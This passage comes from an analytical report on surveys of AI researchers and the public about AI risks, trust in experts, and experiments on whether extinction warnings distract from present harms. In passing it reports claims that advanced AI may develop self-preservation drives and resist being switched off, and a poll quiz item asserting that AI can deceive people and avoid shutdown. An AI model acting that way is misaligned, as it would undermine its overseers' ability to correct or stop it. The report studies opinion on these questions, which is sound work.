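O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers with the UK public by reusing questions from British surveys from 2023. The two groups differed most over the benefits of AI. Some 87% of researchers thought the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives.

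The public and the researchers agreed much more about harms. Given a list of possible negative effects, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. After those, the public chose worse customer service and the researchers chose reduced social contact. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from around the world and the public from one country, although the team found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the rest.

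Despite this agreement, many researchers doubt that the public understands the subject. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, concluded that researchers tend to hold a deficit model of the public, assuming that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it. It also found that researchers want the public involved "downstream", where people use AI, rather than "upstream", where developers and funders decide what to build. In the later analysis, similar shares of researchers in universities, firms and the public sector agreed that most people do not understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Researchers in firms were more likely than the others to think that the public worries too much.

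In replies to the open question, public misunderstanding of AI was the fifth most common worry, while only 0.1% of replies, about four people, mentioned a lack of public involvement in decisions about AI. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research.

These attitudes matter for the deference claim because researchers who hold them have little reason to involve the public in decisions, even about priorities, where computer scientists have no special authority. O'Donovan and colleagues also note that social research has found that the deficit model poorly explains mistrust of earlier technologies. However, two-thirds of the researchers surveyed agreed that the people who create AI systems should be accountable for their effects.

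### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts first surveyed AI researchers in 2016, and did so again in 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results of the last two surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal in October 2025. They contacted researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal during the previous year, and 2,778 people took part in October 2023.

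Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly everyone also answered a broader question, in which they were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

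| What respondents estimated | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 38% |

The 10% in the second row is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered the two versions, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. Naming a particular cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. The estimates therefore depend partly on wording, and a difference between 5% and 10% should carry little weight.

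About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three rounds. The share of researchers who gave them at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, even though the launch of ChatGPT and the first two open letters came between those rounds. AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024, but in late 2025 its lead researcher, Katja Grace, still described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so the latest detailed figures from this series date from October 2023.

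### How both results can be true

Suppose every AI researcher in the world puts the risk of extinction at 5% and worries most about misinformation. The UCL team would find that nobody names existential risk, AI Impacts would find a median of 5%, and both would be correct. An open question about people's biggest worry shows only their top concern, whereas a question about probability shows how likely they think a particular danger is, even if they would not have mentioned it.

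The AI Impacts survey contains evidence that many researchers hold both views. Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserves over the next 30 years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% saying it deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion came next at 79%, and 71% said the same of worsening economic inequality. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern, just below biased systems that make injustice worse. These respondents came from the same pool that put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5% or more.

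O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey with a consistent result. Luye Bao and colleagues questioned 2,352 AI scientists and classed 41% as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

Researchers could believe in a 5% chance of extinction and still name something else as their main worry, because people seldom worry in proportion to expected harm, and a danger with no date troubles them less than one in today's news. Still, a 5% chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of 400 million lives, far more than anyone expects from deepfakes, so a sceptic could argue that the researchers didn't believe the figure and picked a small number because someone asked for one. That may be true of some. Some respondents may also have had milder outcomes in mind than extinction. Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and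 has the impression that AI researchers often express more concern about other outcomes. The answers therefore do not fully support headlines about a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

### Criticisms of the surveys

Most people invited to either survey did not reply. Counting only completed surveys, the response rate was about 14% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey and 5% for UCL's. Grace compares 15% with 4%, but the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, while the 4% includes only people whose answers UCL analysed. AI Impacts paid participants about $50 each, which probably explains some of the gap.

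Grace also objected that the UCL team had left out a fifth of its completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they kept only those from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form. They accept that people who answer such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly typical of the field.

A low response rate distorts results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme example, a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about AI and existential risk. Before the event, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50%, ten times the AI Impacts figure. The wording and format differed slightly and the audience answered more than two years later, but people who choose to attend such an event are also far from a random sample.

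To avoid attracting mainly worried people, AI Impacts mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in its invitation. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Grace looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so committed campaigners cannot be the reason for that figure. But the same result makes the estimate less informative, because people who have hardly considered a question can offer only a first impression.

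Other critics object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for forecasts treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are.

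Grace replies that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and that well-informed people's guesses are better than unspoken ones. Half the respondents also rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before anyone mentioned extinction. Grace says the survey corrected an old belief that nobody working in AI fears for humanity's survival, which would have given the public a strong reason not to worry.

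A more technical objection is that people are bad at expressing tiny probabilities as percentages. In a 2023 study that Grace discusses, a group of respondents gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when researchers showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that somebody who meant one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%, and that researchers who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. Both points are reasonable, but nobody appears to have run the obvious test of asking AI researchers in the "1 in X" format.

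Some critics also suspect the surveyors' motives. AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and gives high priority to existential risk from AI. Grace says that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Jack Stilgoe, a member of the UCL team, has described claims about extinction as a possible smokescreen. Neither team's views make its figures wrong, but they may help explain why AI Impacts asked for a probability of extinction and the UCL team invited respondents to name a single worry.

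Whom a survey invites matters at least as much. Margaret Mitchell, the Hugging Face scientist who opposed the pause letter, pointed out to Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The survey therefore missed many researchers who study AI's social effects, and they would probably have given more weight to present harms. Company insiders are a minority in the UCL sample, and O'Donovan and colleagues fear that researchers will become harder to reach as more of them join firms that prefer secrecy.

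### What the sceptics know

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a much smaller survey of 111 people, about a tenth of those invited. Two-thirds were academics and about 9% worked on AI safety. Most of the invitations went to people who had published papers at one large machine-learning conference, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the study.

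The researchers' answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The first group wanted AGI sooner than the second did.

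Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve researchers' concern.

Field also tested whether respondents knew AI safety terms such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. For example, a system designed to cure a disease and one designed to win at chess would both fail if switched off, so both would have a reason to prevent that. Field writes in the abstract that 21% of experts had heard of this idea, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only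 heard the name, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little.

Respondents who knew AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think the risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. This resembles the deficit model, which explains public scepticism by a lack of knowledge, but applies it to researchers. The evidence for Field's explanation is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry may also lead people to read about AI safety, rather than the reverse. Field gave respondents short articles, some of which warned about advanced AI, and found no clear change in their views. A single article is a weak test, but it would probably have shifted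 some views if lack of knowledge were the main reason for scepticism. Researchers can also accept the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term, as 51% expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

### Opinion since 2024

AI has advanced a lot since these researchers were surveyed. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the UCL survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and the AI Impacts figures are older.

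More recent evidence suggests greater alarm. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow the most advanced AI development. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that after Jacob Coxon's warning that September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". People who sign statements or speak out are self-selected, so they are a poor guide to what others think. But a survey of AI researchers, described in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.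 In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% had said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys' questions differ too much to measure the change, but a rise in support for slowing development is plausible.

Greater alarm among researchers does not necessarily mean that existential risk is now the top worry for most of them. In 2024, only a small minority named it as their top worry, even among those who thought AGI was inevitable. Repeating the UCL question would show whether that has changed.

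Even a new survey could not establish which researchers are right. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and Dietterich doubts that most people who fill in such surveys analyse the risks carefully. Surveys can correct false claims about the profession, such as that no serious researcher fears extinction or that most researchers rank it first. But they cannot support O'Donovan and colleagues' further recommendation that policymakers and researchers should work on risks of clear public concern rather than speculate about future ones. That advice may be good, but the number of researchers who name a worry does not measure how likely or severe it is, and governments that took their priorities from the UCL list would put hype ahead of bias.

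## What the public worries about and whom it trusts

The deference claim assumes that the public trusts experts on AI, but trust can mean several things. People may believe what experts tell them about the technology, accept their view of which problems should come first, or want them to supervise it. Hardwig's case for deference supports only believing experts on matters of evidence. Recent polls, mostly American, suggest that people think AI scientists are competent but doubt that they share the public's values. The polls also show that people who trust AI companies want fewer restrictions on AI, while people who trust the government want more.

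### What people worry about

In August 2024 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,410 American adults about specific worries about AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. The figure was 57% for AI weakening the connection between people, 56% for job loss and 55% for biased decisions. Impersonation and misuse of personal data were also common worries.

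Jobs stand out more when people name their worries themselves. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), 330 US adults wrote down what they feared and hoped for from AI. The most common theme was fewer jobs, with 144 mentions, compared with 66 for irresponsible use, such as crime and surveillance, and 55 for misinformation. In Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), a poll of 2,036 Americans, about a third raised jobs in their own words. When given two statements to choose from, 49% expected AI to leave too many people without work and 37% expected it to create new jobs as earlier technologies did. A year earlier, the split was 44% to 43%.

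Jobs ranked lower among the AI researchers who answered UCL's open question. One likely reason is that researchers think about what others might do with their work, while many people in the general public think about their own pay. In early 2026, 41% of employed Americans were worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

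In polls, concern about extinction is nearly as common as these worries and does not displace them. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll for the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults whether various risks were good reasons not to develop superhuman AI. About 66% said human extinction was a good reason, and 65% said the same of power being concentrated in the hands of whoever creates the technology. Support barely varied across the list, so the poll gives little indication of which risk people would put first.

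Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, got more informative answers by asking about likelihood and impact separately. In October 2023, 396 registered US voters and 118 machine-learning researchers estimated how likely each of 18 scenarios was in the next decade or two, and how much damage it would do. The scenarios ranged from discrimination and loss of privacy to terrorist weapons, the collapse of civilisation and extinction. Both groups thought existential scenarios much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging.

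Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that policy should balance all classes of risk, "effectively nullifying the near-vs-long-term debate". That goes too far, because nobody asked the voters how they would divide limited money between near-term and existential risks.

These surveys do not establish how AI ranks among all public problems. Fathom comes closest. It found that 82% of respondents had seen, read or heard at least some news about AI in the past year, slightly more than for the cost of health care (79%) and less than for the cost of living (89%). Fathom's inference that AI has become "a central concern" does not follow, because people hear a lot about many things that they do not consider urgent. The surveys measured concern and awareness rather than salience, and they predate the expert warnings of September 2026.

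### How experts and the public differ

Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States, drawn from authors and speakers at 21 conferences. Unlike AI Impacts, Pew included conferences on ethics, policy and social science. The experts and the public disagreed widely about AI's benefits but much less about several present harms.

| | US public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
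| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that the government will regulate too little than too much | about 60% | 56% |

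The gap of 50 percentage points between experts and the public on "jobs" is the best-known result, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, includes it in its highlights. However, that question was about how people do their jobs, not how many will have one. The gap is 25 points on whether there will be fewer jobs, and only 19% of the experts expected AI to create more jobs than it removes.

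The experts also disagreed with each other. 63% of the men expected AI to have a good effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked for companies. People who relied on experts to decide whether to trust AI companies would therefore get different answers from university and company experts.

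Americans are far less optimistic about AI than experts are. They expect it to do more harm and to spread more slowly. Stanford HAI cites forecasts in which the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Many Americans have probably never seen the experts' forecasts, so this gap is not evidence that they considered and rejected them. But experts do not seem to have reassured the public.

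The voters in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study were also more worried than the researchers. They rated the risks as more likely and more damaging overall, gave existential scenarios a higher probability, and were keener to slow development. However, the samples were small, and fewer than 2% of the 8,000 researchers the team emailed took part.

Moreira and colleagues compared their 330 participants with the 100 people whom *Time* magazine named the most influential in AI in 2023, using the hopes and fears those people expressed in the magazine's interviews. Job loss was the most common theme for this group too, followed by loss of privacy. Among the 100, the views of younger people, academics and non-billionaires were closest to the public's, and those of older people were furthest away.

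The comparison is rough because journalists tailored each interview to the person's work, and the list includes artists and political advisers as well as scientists and company heads. Moreira and colleagues also suggest that influential people emphasise regulation "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money, but interviews can't establish that motive.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

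*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* surveyed 71,922 people and found that majorities in most countries trust scientists and agree that they should be more involved in policymaking. But people trust scientists who work on AI less than scientists in general.

The best evidence comes from *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), which used a national panel of US adults that a polling company recruited by random sampling. In February 2024, 1,555 people rated AI scientists and scientists in general, and 1,716 did so in February 2025. For comparison, 1,538 people rated climate scientists in November 2023.

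Each group of scientists received scores from 1 to 5 on 13 items, which Walter and colleagues grouped into five factors:

- credibility, which covers whether scientists are competent, trustworthy and share the respondent's values
- prudence, which includes whether their work has unintended consequences
- freedom from bias
- self-correction, such as catching mistakes and preventing fraud
- benefit to the country and to the respondent.

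AI scientists had the lowest overall score in both years. The table shows some of the items, with higher scores being more favourable.

| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
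| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the low rating mainly to a belief that AI science causes unintended consequences, the item on which AI scientists scored worst. That belief is only part of the explanation, because AI scientists scored 0.52 points below scientists in general on unintended consequences, just as far below on shared values, and slightly further below on trustworthiness (0.59). They scored close to the other groups on catching mistakes, so the public does not seem to think their research is unusually sloppy.

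Americans rate AI scientists well above the midpoint of 3 for competence, which matters most for stating facts, but below it for sharing people's values, which matters more for setting priorities. Nobody asked directly whether AI scientists should decide which harms come first, but people who doubt that these scientists share their values seem unlikely to want that.

The questions did not specify which AI scientists, so some respondents may have pictured university researchers and others Sam Altman. Bryson Gillette's poll results suggest that the difference matters. Asked whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety, respondents ranked AI researchers at universities first, followed by international bodies and AI researchers at non-profits.

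The low ratings did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more people used AI, so unfamiliarity is probably not the whole explanation. Party politics does not seem to be the main cause either. In 2025, liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, lead researcher Dror Walter says AI has not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

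### Whom people want in charge

Polls about who should oversee AI seem to show much more faith in experts, but the organisations behind them have views of their own and asked about different things.

| Poll | Question | Most popular answer | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | Whom do you trust to ensure that AI develops with proper guardrails? | Independent experts, 56% | 50% |
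| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI? | Scientific organisations and national regulators | Fourth |
| RAND, March–April 2025 | Whom would you trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI? | "None of the above" | Moderate support |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, October 2023 | Who should manage risks from advanced AI? | International treaties and organisations, and non-governmental organisations, over 50% | About 26% |

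Fathom promotes independent organisations that would verify the safety of AI systems, and its report presents the 56% as support for that approach. It says that Americans trust independent experts "far more than government or industry". Trust is much lower for elected officials in Washington (35%) and federal agencies (42%). But AI companies are only six points behind the experts, and the shares who trust each of these two groups "a lot" are nearly equal, at 22% and 20%. Fathom's wording may also have helped the experts, since it called them "independent" and mentioned groups "representing the public interest", without specifying who the experts are or how a government would choose them.

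The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the Bryson Gillette poll, published its call for a ban on superintelligence less than three weeks after the interviews ended. Before answering, respondents read descriptions of advanced AI that mentioned both great benefits and serious risks. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Their top three choices to decide whether and how development should go ahead were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations.

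Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a paper presented at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The respondents came from a panel run by RAND, the research organisation where all three researchers work. Of those surveyed, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10. But when asked to choose whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, more picked "none of the above" than any other answer. Among those who chose somebody, more than half preferred either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

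Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a sign that people had no opinion yet. It could equally mean that they trusted nobody on the list, which included governments, private firms and partnerships but no scientists or independent experts. People who thought monitoring more important tended to name somebody. Each extra point on the ten-point importance scale raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership rather than "none of the above" by about 23%, and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%.

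In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study, more than half of both voters and researchers wanted international treaties and organisations to manage the risks. That option covered bodies as different as the United Nations and small charities, so it is hard to know which kind people had in mind. About 15% of the machine-learning researchers wanted companies to be in charge, compared with about 26% of the voters.

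Together these polls show that people support involving experts in overseeing AI but have considerable doubts about every institution that might do it. Most of the polls ask people to choose among overseers, so a preference for scientists over politicians may reflect a low opinion of politicians. People may also want scientists to supervise companies because they think AI needs more control, so wanting expert oversight doesn't imply complacency.

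### Why country averages cannot settle the matter

Comparisons between countries are an imperfect test of whether trust makes people less worried. In a spring 2025 Ipsos survey reported by Stanford HAI, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The global average was 54%, and Singapore's share was the highest at 81%. Americans are also among the most worried about AI, while people in Southeast Asia tend to be trusting and optimistic.

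The pattern looks much weaker in other countries. The National (2025) lists the countries most and least concerned about AI in a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries. Some of them also appear in the Ipsos survey, and the table pairs those with similar levels of trust.

| Country | Trust own government to regulate AI | Concern about AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | Among the highest |
| Japan | 32% | Among the lowest |
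| Australia | 46% | Among the highest |
| South Korea | 46% | The lowest |
| Brazil | 48% | Among the highest |
| Turkey | 48% | Among the lowest |

Even if countries with more trust always had less worry, that would not show that trusting individuals worry less. Suppose 30% of people in one country trust their government on AI and 60% worry about the technology, while in another country 80% trust the government and 30% worry. Within each country, people who trust the government might still worry exactly as much as those who don't. People in the second country might worry less because their jobs are more secure, or because their news covers AI's benefits more.

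The trust figures also depend on wording. When Pew asked Americans whether they trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively", 44% said yes, 13 points more than in the Ipsos survey. All these figures measure trust in governments, whereas the deference claim is about experts.

### Whether people who trust more worry less

Data on individuals are more useful. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyses a nationally representative US survey from 2023 that measured each respondent's trust, perceived risk and support for regulating AI. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, while those who trusted AI companies or AI itself were less likely to. People who saw more risk in AI also tended to want more regulation.

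The result for companies best fits the deference claim. Someone who believes that OpenAI or Google will act responsibly may see little need for a law. But trust might not be the cause, since people who like AI would probably both trust the companies and oppose restrictions. Participants answered questions about slowing or banning advanced AI, so the study provides little evidence on whether more trusting people neglect biased software or deepfakes.

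The result for government counts against a general link between trust and passivity. People who expect officials to enforce a rule properly have more reason to ask for one than people who think the government incompetent. Voters who demand a law still leave the details and enforcement to others, but they have not neglected the problem.

Evidence on trust in scientists is older and less direct. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, used a Pew survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, completed in March 2020. They combined trust in scientists, the government, the military, the news media and business leaders into one score. The score was only weakly linked to whether people thought AI was good for society, and it can't isolate the effect of trusting scientists.

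Rice and Wu also cite two national studies that measure trust in science separately. In a US survey from early 2020, people who trusted scientists were more likely to support AI, and in Spain, people who distrusted science were more likely to oppose it. Both studies came before the open letters of 2023, and trusting scientists may have different effects now that some of them warn about AI. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) again found, in a more recent US survey, that concern about AI was related to general trust in science.

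In Walter and colleagues' data, people who thought AI scientists more credible were more likely to support federal funding for AI research, even after the researchers allowed for political views and the other four factors. Trust in AI scientists currently seems to go with support for their work, but people can support that work and still worry about the harm that AI products do.

Bryson Gillette found that about one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share rose to 30% among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, perhaps because people who trust no one feel less protected, or perhaps because worry makes them suspicious of everyone. Distrust was also more common among people who had never used AI, at 35%.

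The same poll offers some support for the idea that people rely on companies when they know little about AI. Respondents took a short quiz on what AI can already do. Low scorers most often chose technology companies to decide how advanced AI should develop, while high scorers preferred international scientific organisations. High scorers were also more likely to think that AI as capable as human experts should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe (71%, compared with 45% of low scorers).

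The quiz partly measured alarm, though, because to get full marks, respondents had to say that AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down. Both answers may be right, but anyone who gives them already has a reason to worry. Other signs of familiarity with AI had the opposite association. Among people who said their knowledge was advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, and so did 39% of daily users. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, similarly concludes that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic, but can be more concerned about particular risks.

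### Whether trust leads to inaction

If trust made people less worried, it would probably weaken demand for regulation without removing it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 83% among people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country and 43% among those who expected a very positive effect. It was 53% among Republicans and 77% among Democrats.

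Support for regulation in a poll is a weak sign of political pressure, because agreeing takes no effort and people sometimes agree with conflicting proposals. In the Bryson Gillette poll, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among people who worked in AI, yet 52% of them also supported unrestricted development, so at least some must have backed both.

These surveys also do not show what people do about the harms that worry them. A person who fears voice-cloning scams could agree on a code word with relatives, and one who fears biased hiring software could complain to a regulator or join a campaign. Someone who trusts AI companies might do none of these things, but might also have more faith that complaining works. Until researchers compare such actions among people with different levels of trust, the link between trusting experts and neglecting present harms is mostly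 conjecture. If the link exists, it is most likely to appear among people who trust AI companies.

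## Experiments on how warnings change people's concerns

Polls can show what views worried people hold, but not what made them worried. Experiments can show the cause, because researchers decide at random who reads a warning. The groups are then alike apart from what they read, so any difference in their answers comes from the reading or from chance. Researchers have tested the distraction claim directly in experiments on AI warnings and found little support for it among ordinary readers. None of these experiments appears to have tested the deference claim.

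### Extinction headlines and present harms

The main test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They ran Study 1 in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

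Each study had four groups. One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with the opening lines of the article. Another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in writing style.

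Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on some or all of these measures:

- capability, meaning how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome
- likelihood, meaning how probable the outcome was within ten years
- impact, meaning how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1 used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people might be mixing likelihood and impact in their answers, so they asked about the two separately in Study 2. Study 3 included all three measures.

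As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how those ratings changed.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | P value | Adjusted P value |
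|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though most are small enough to be due to chance. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened.

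A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect, but this is less reliable when they run many tests, because some will fall below 0.05 by luck. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could expect three or four such results even if the headlines changed nothing. Adjusting for the number of tests raised the P value for the drop in Study 2 from below 0.005 to 0.051, just over the usual limit.

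That is a weak reason to dismiss the drop, since the limit is a convention and 0.051 is hardly different from 0.049. Study 3, with 4,800 participants, provides a better reason, because it found a small rise of 0.11 instead. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a true fall of 0.42 among those participants is unlikely. However, Study 3 was not an exact repeat of Study 2. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each of them rated one randomly chosen present harm, while people in Study 3 rated all the harms on the list. The headlines may still have affected British readers, or how people saw particular harms.

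Even in Study 2, people may not have become less concerned overall. The headlines that made present harms seem less significant also made them seem more likely. If someone would have rated both the likelihood and the impact of biased decisions at 7, the average changes would move likelihood to 7.36 and impact to 6.58. The product of the two ratings would fall from 49 to 48.4. Points on a scale are not real probabilities, so this calculation is only illustrative, but it suggests that the two changes could have roughly cancelled out.

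Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than their title's claim that warnings of existential risk "do not distract". For the people in Study 3, something close to the title is justified. On all three ten-point measures, the confidence intervals rule out a fall of much more than 0.2 points, so any distraction from the headlines was small.

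The results also give some support to the opposing theory, that worry about one AI risk spreads to others. In Study 1, reading about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing present harms, and this result easily survived the adjustment. In Study 3, the rise was smaller and did not survive the adjustment, so any spillover is probably weak too.

In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. Gilardi says people are "much more worried" about present risks in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the study. But the three main measures covered how likely and how significant each outcome was, not how worried people felt. Participants also rated the impact of existential and present risks about equally, whereas American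 voters surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought existential scenarios more damaging. If participants in the Zurich experiments rated every serious harm near the top of the scale, they would have had little room to rate extinction higher, even if they thought it worse.

### What the Zurich experiments leave open

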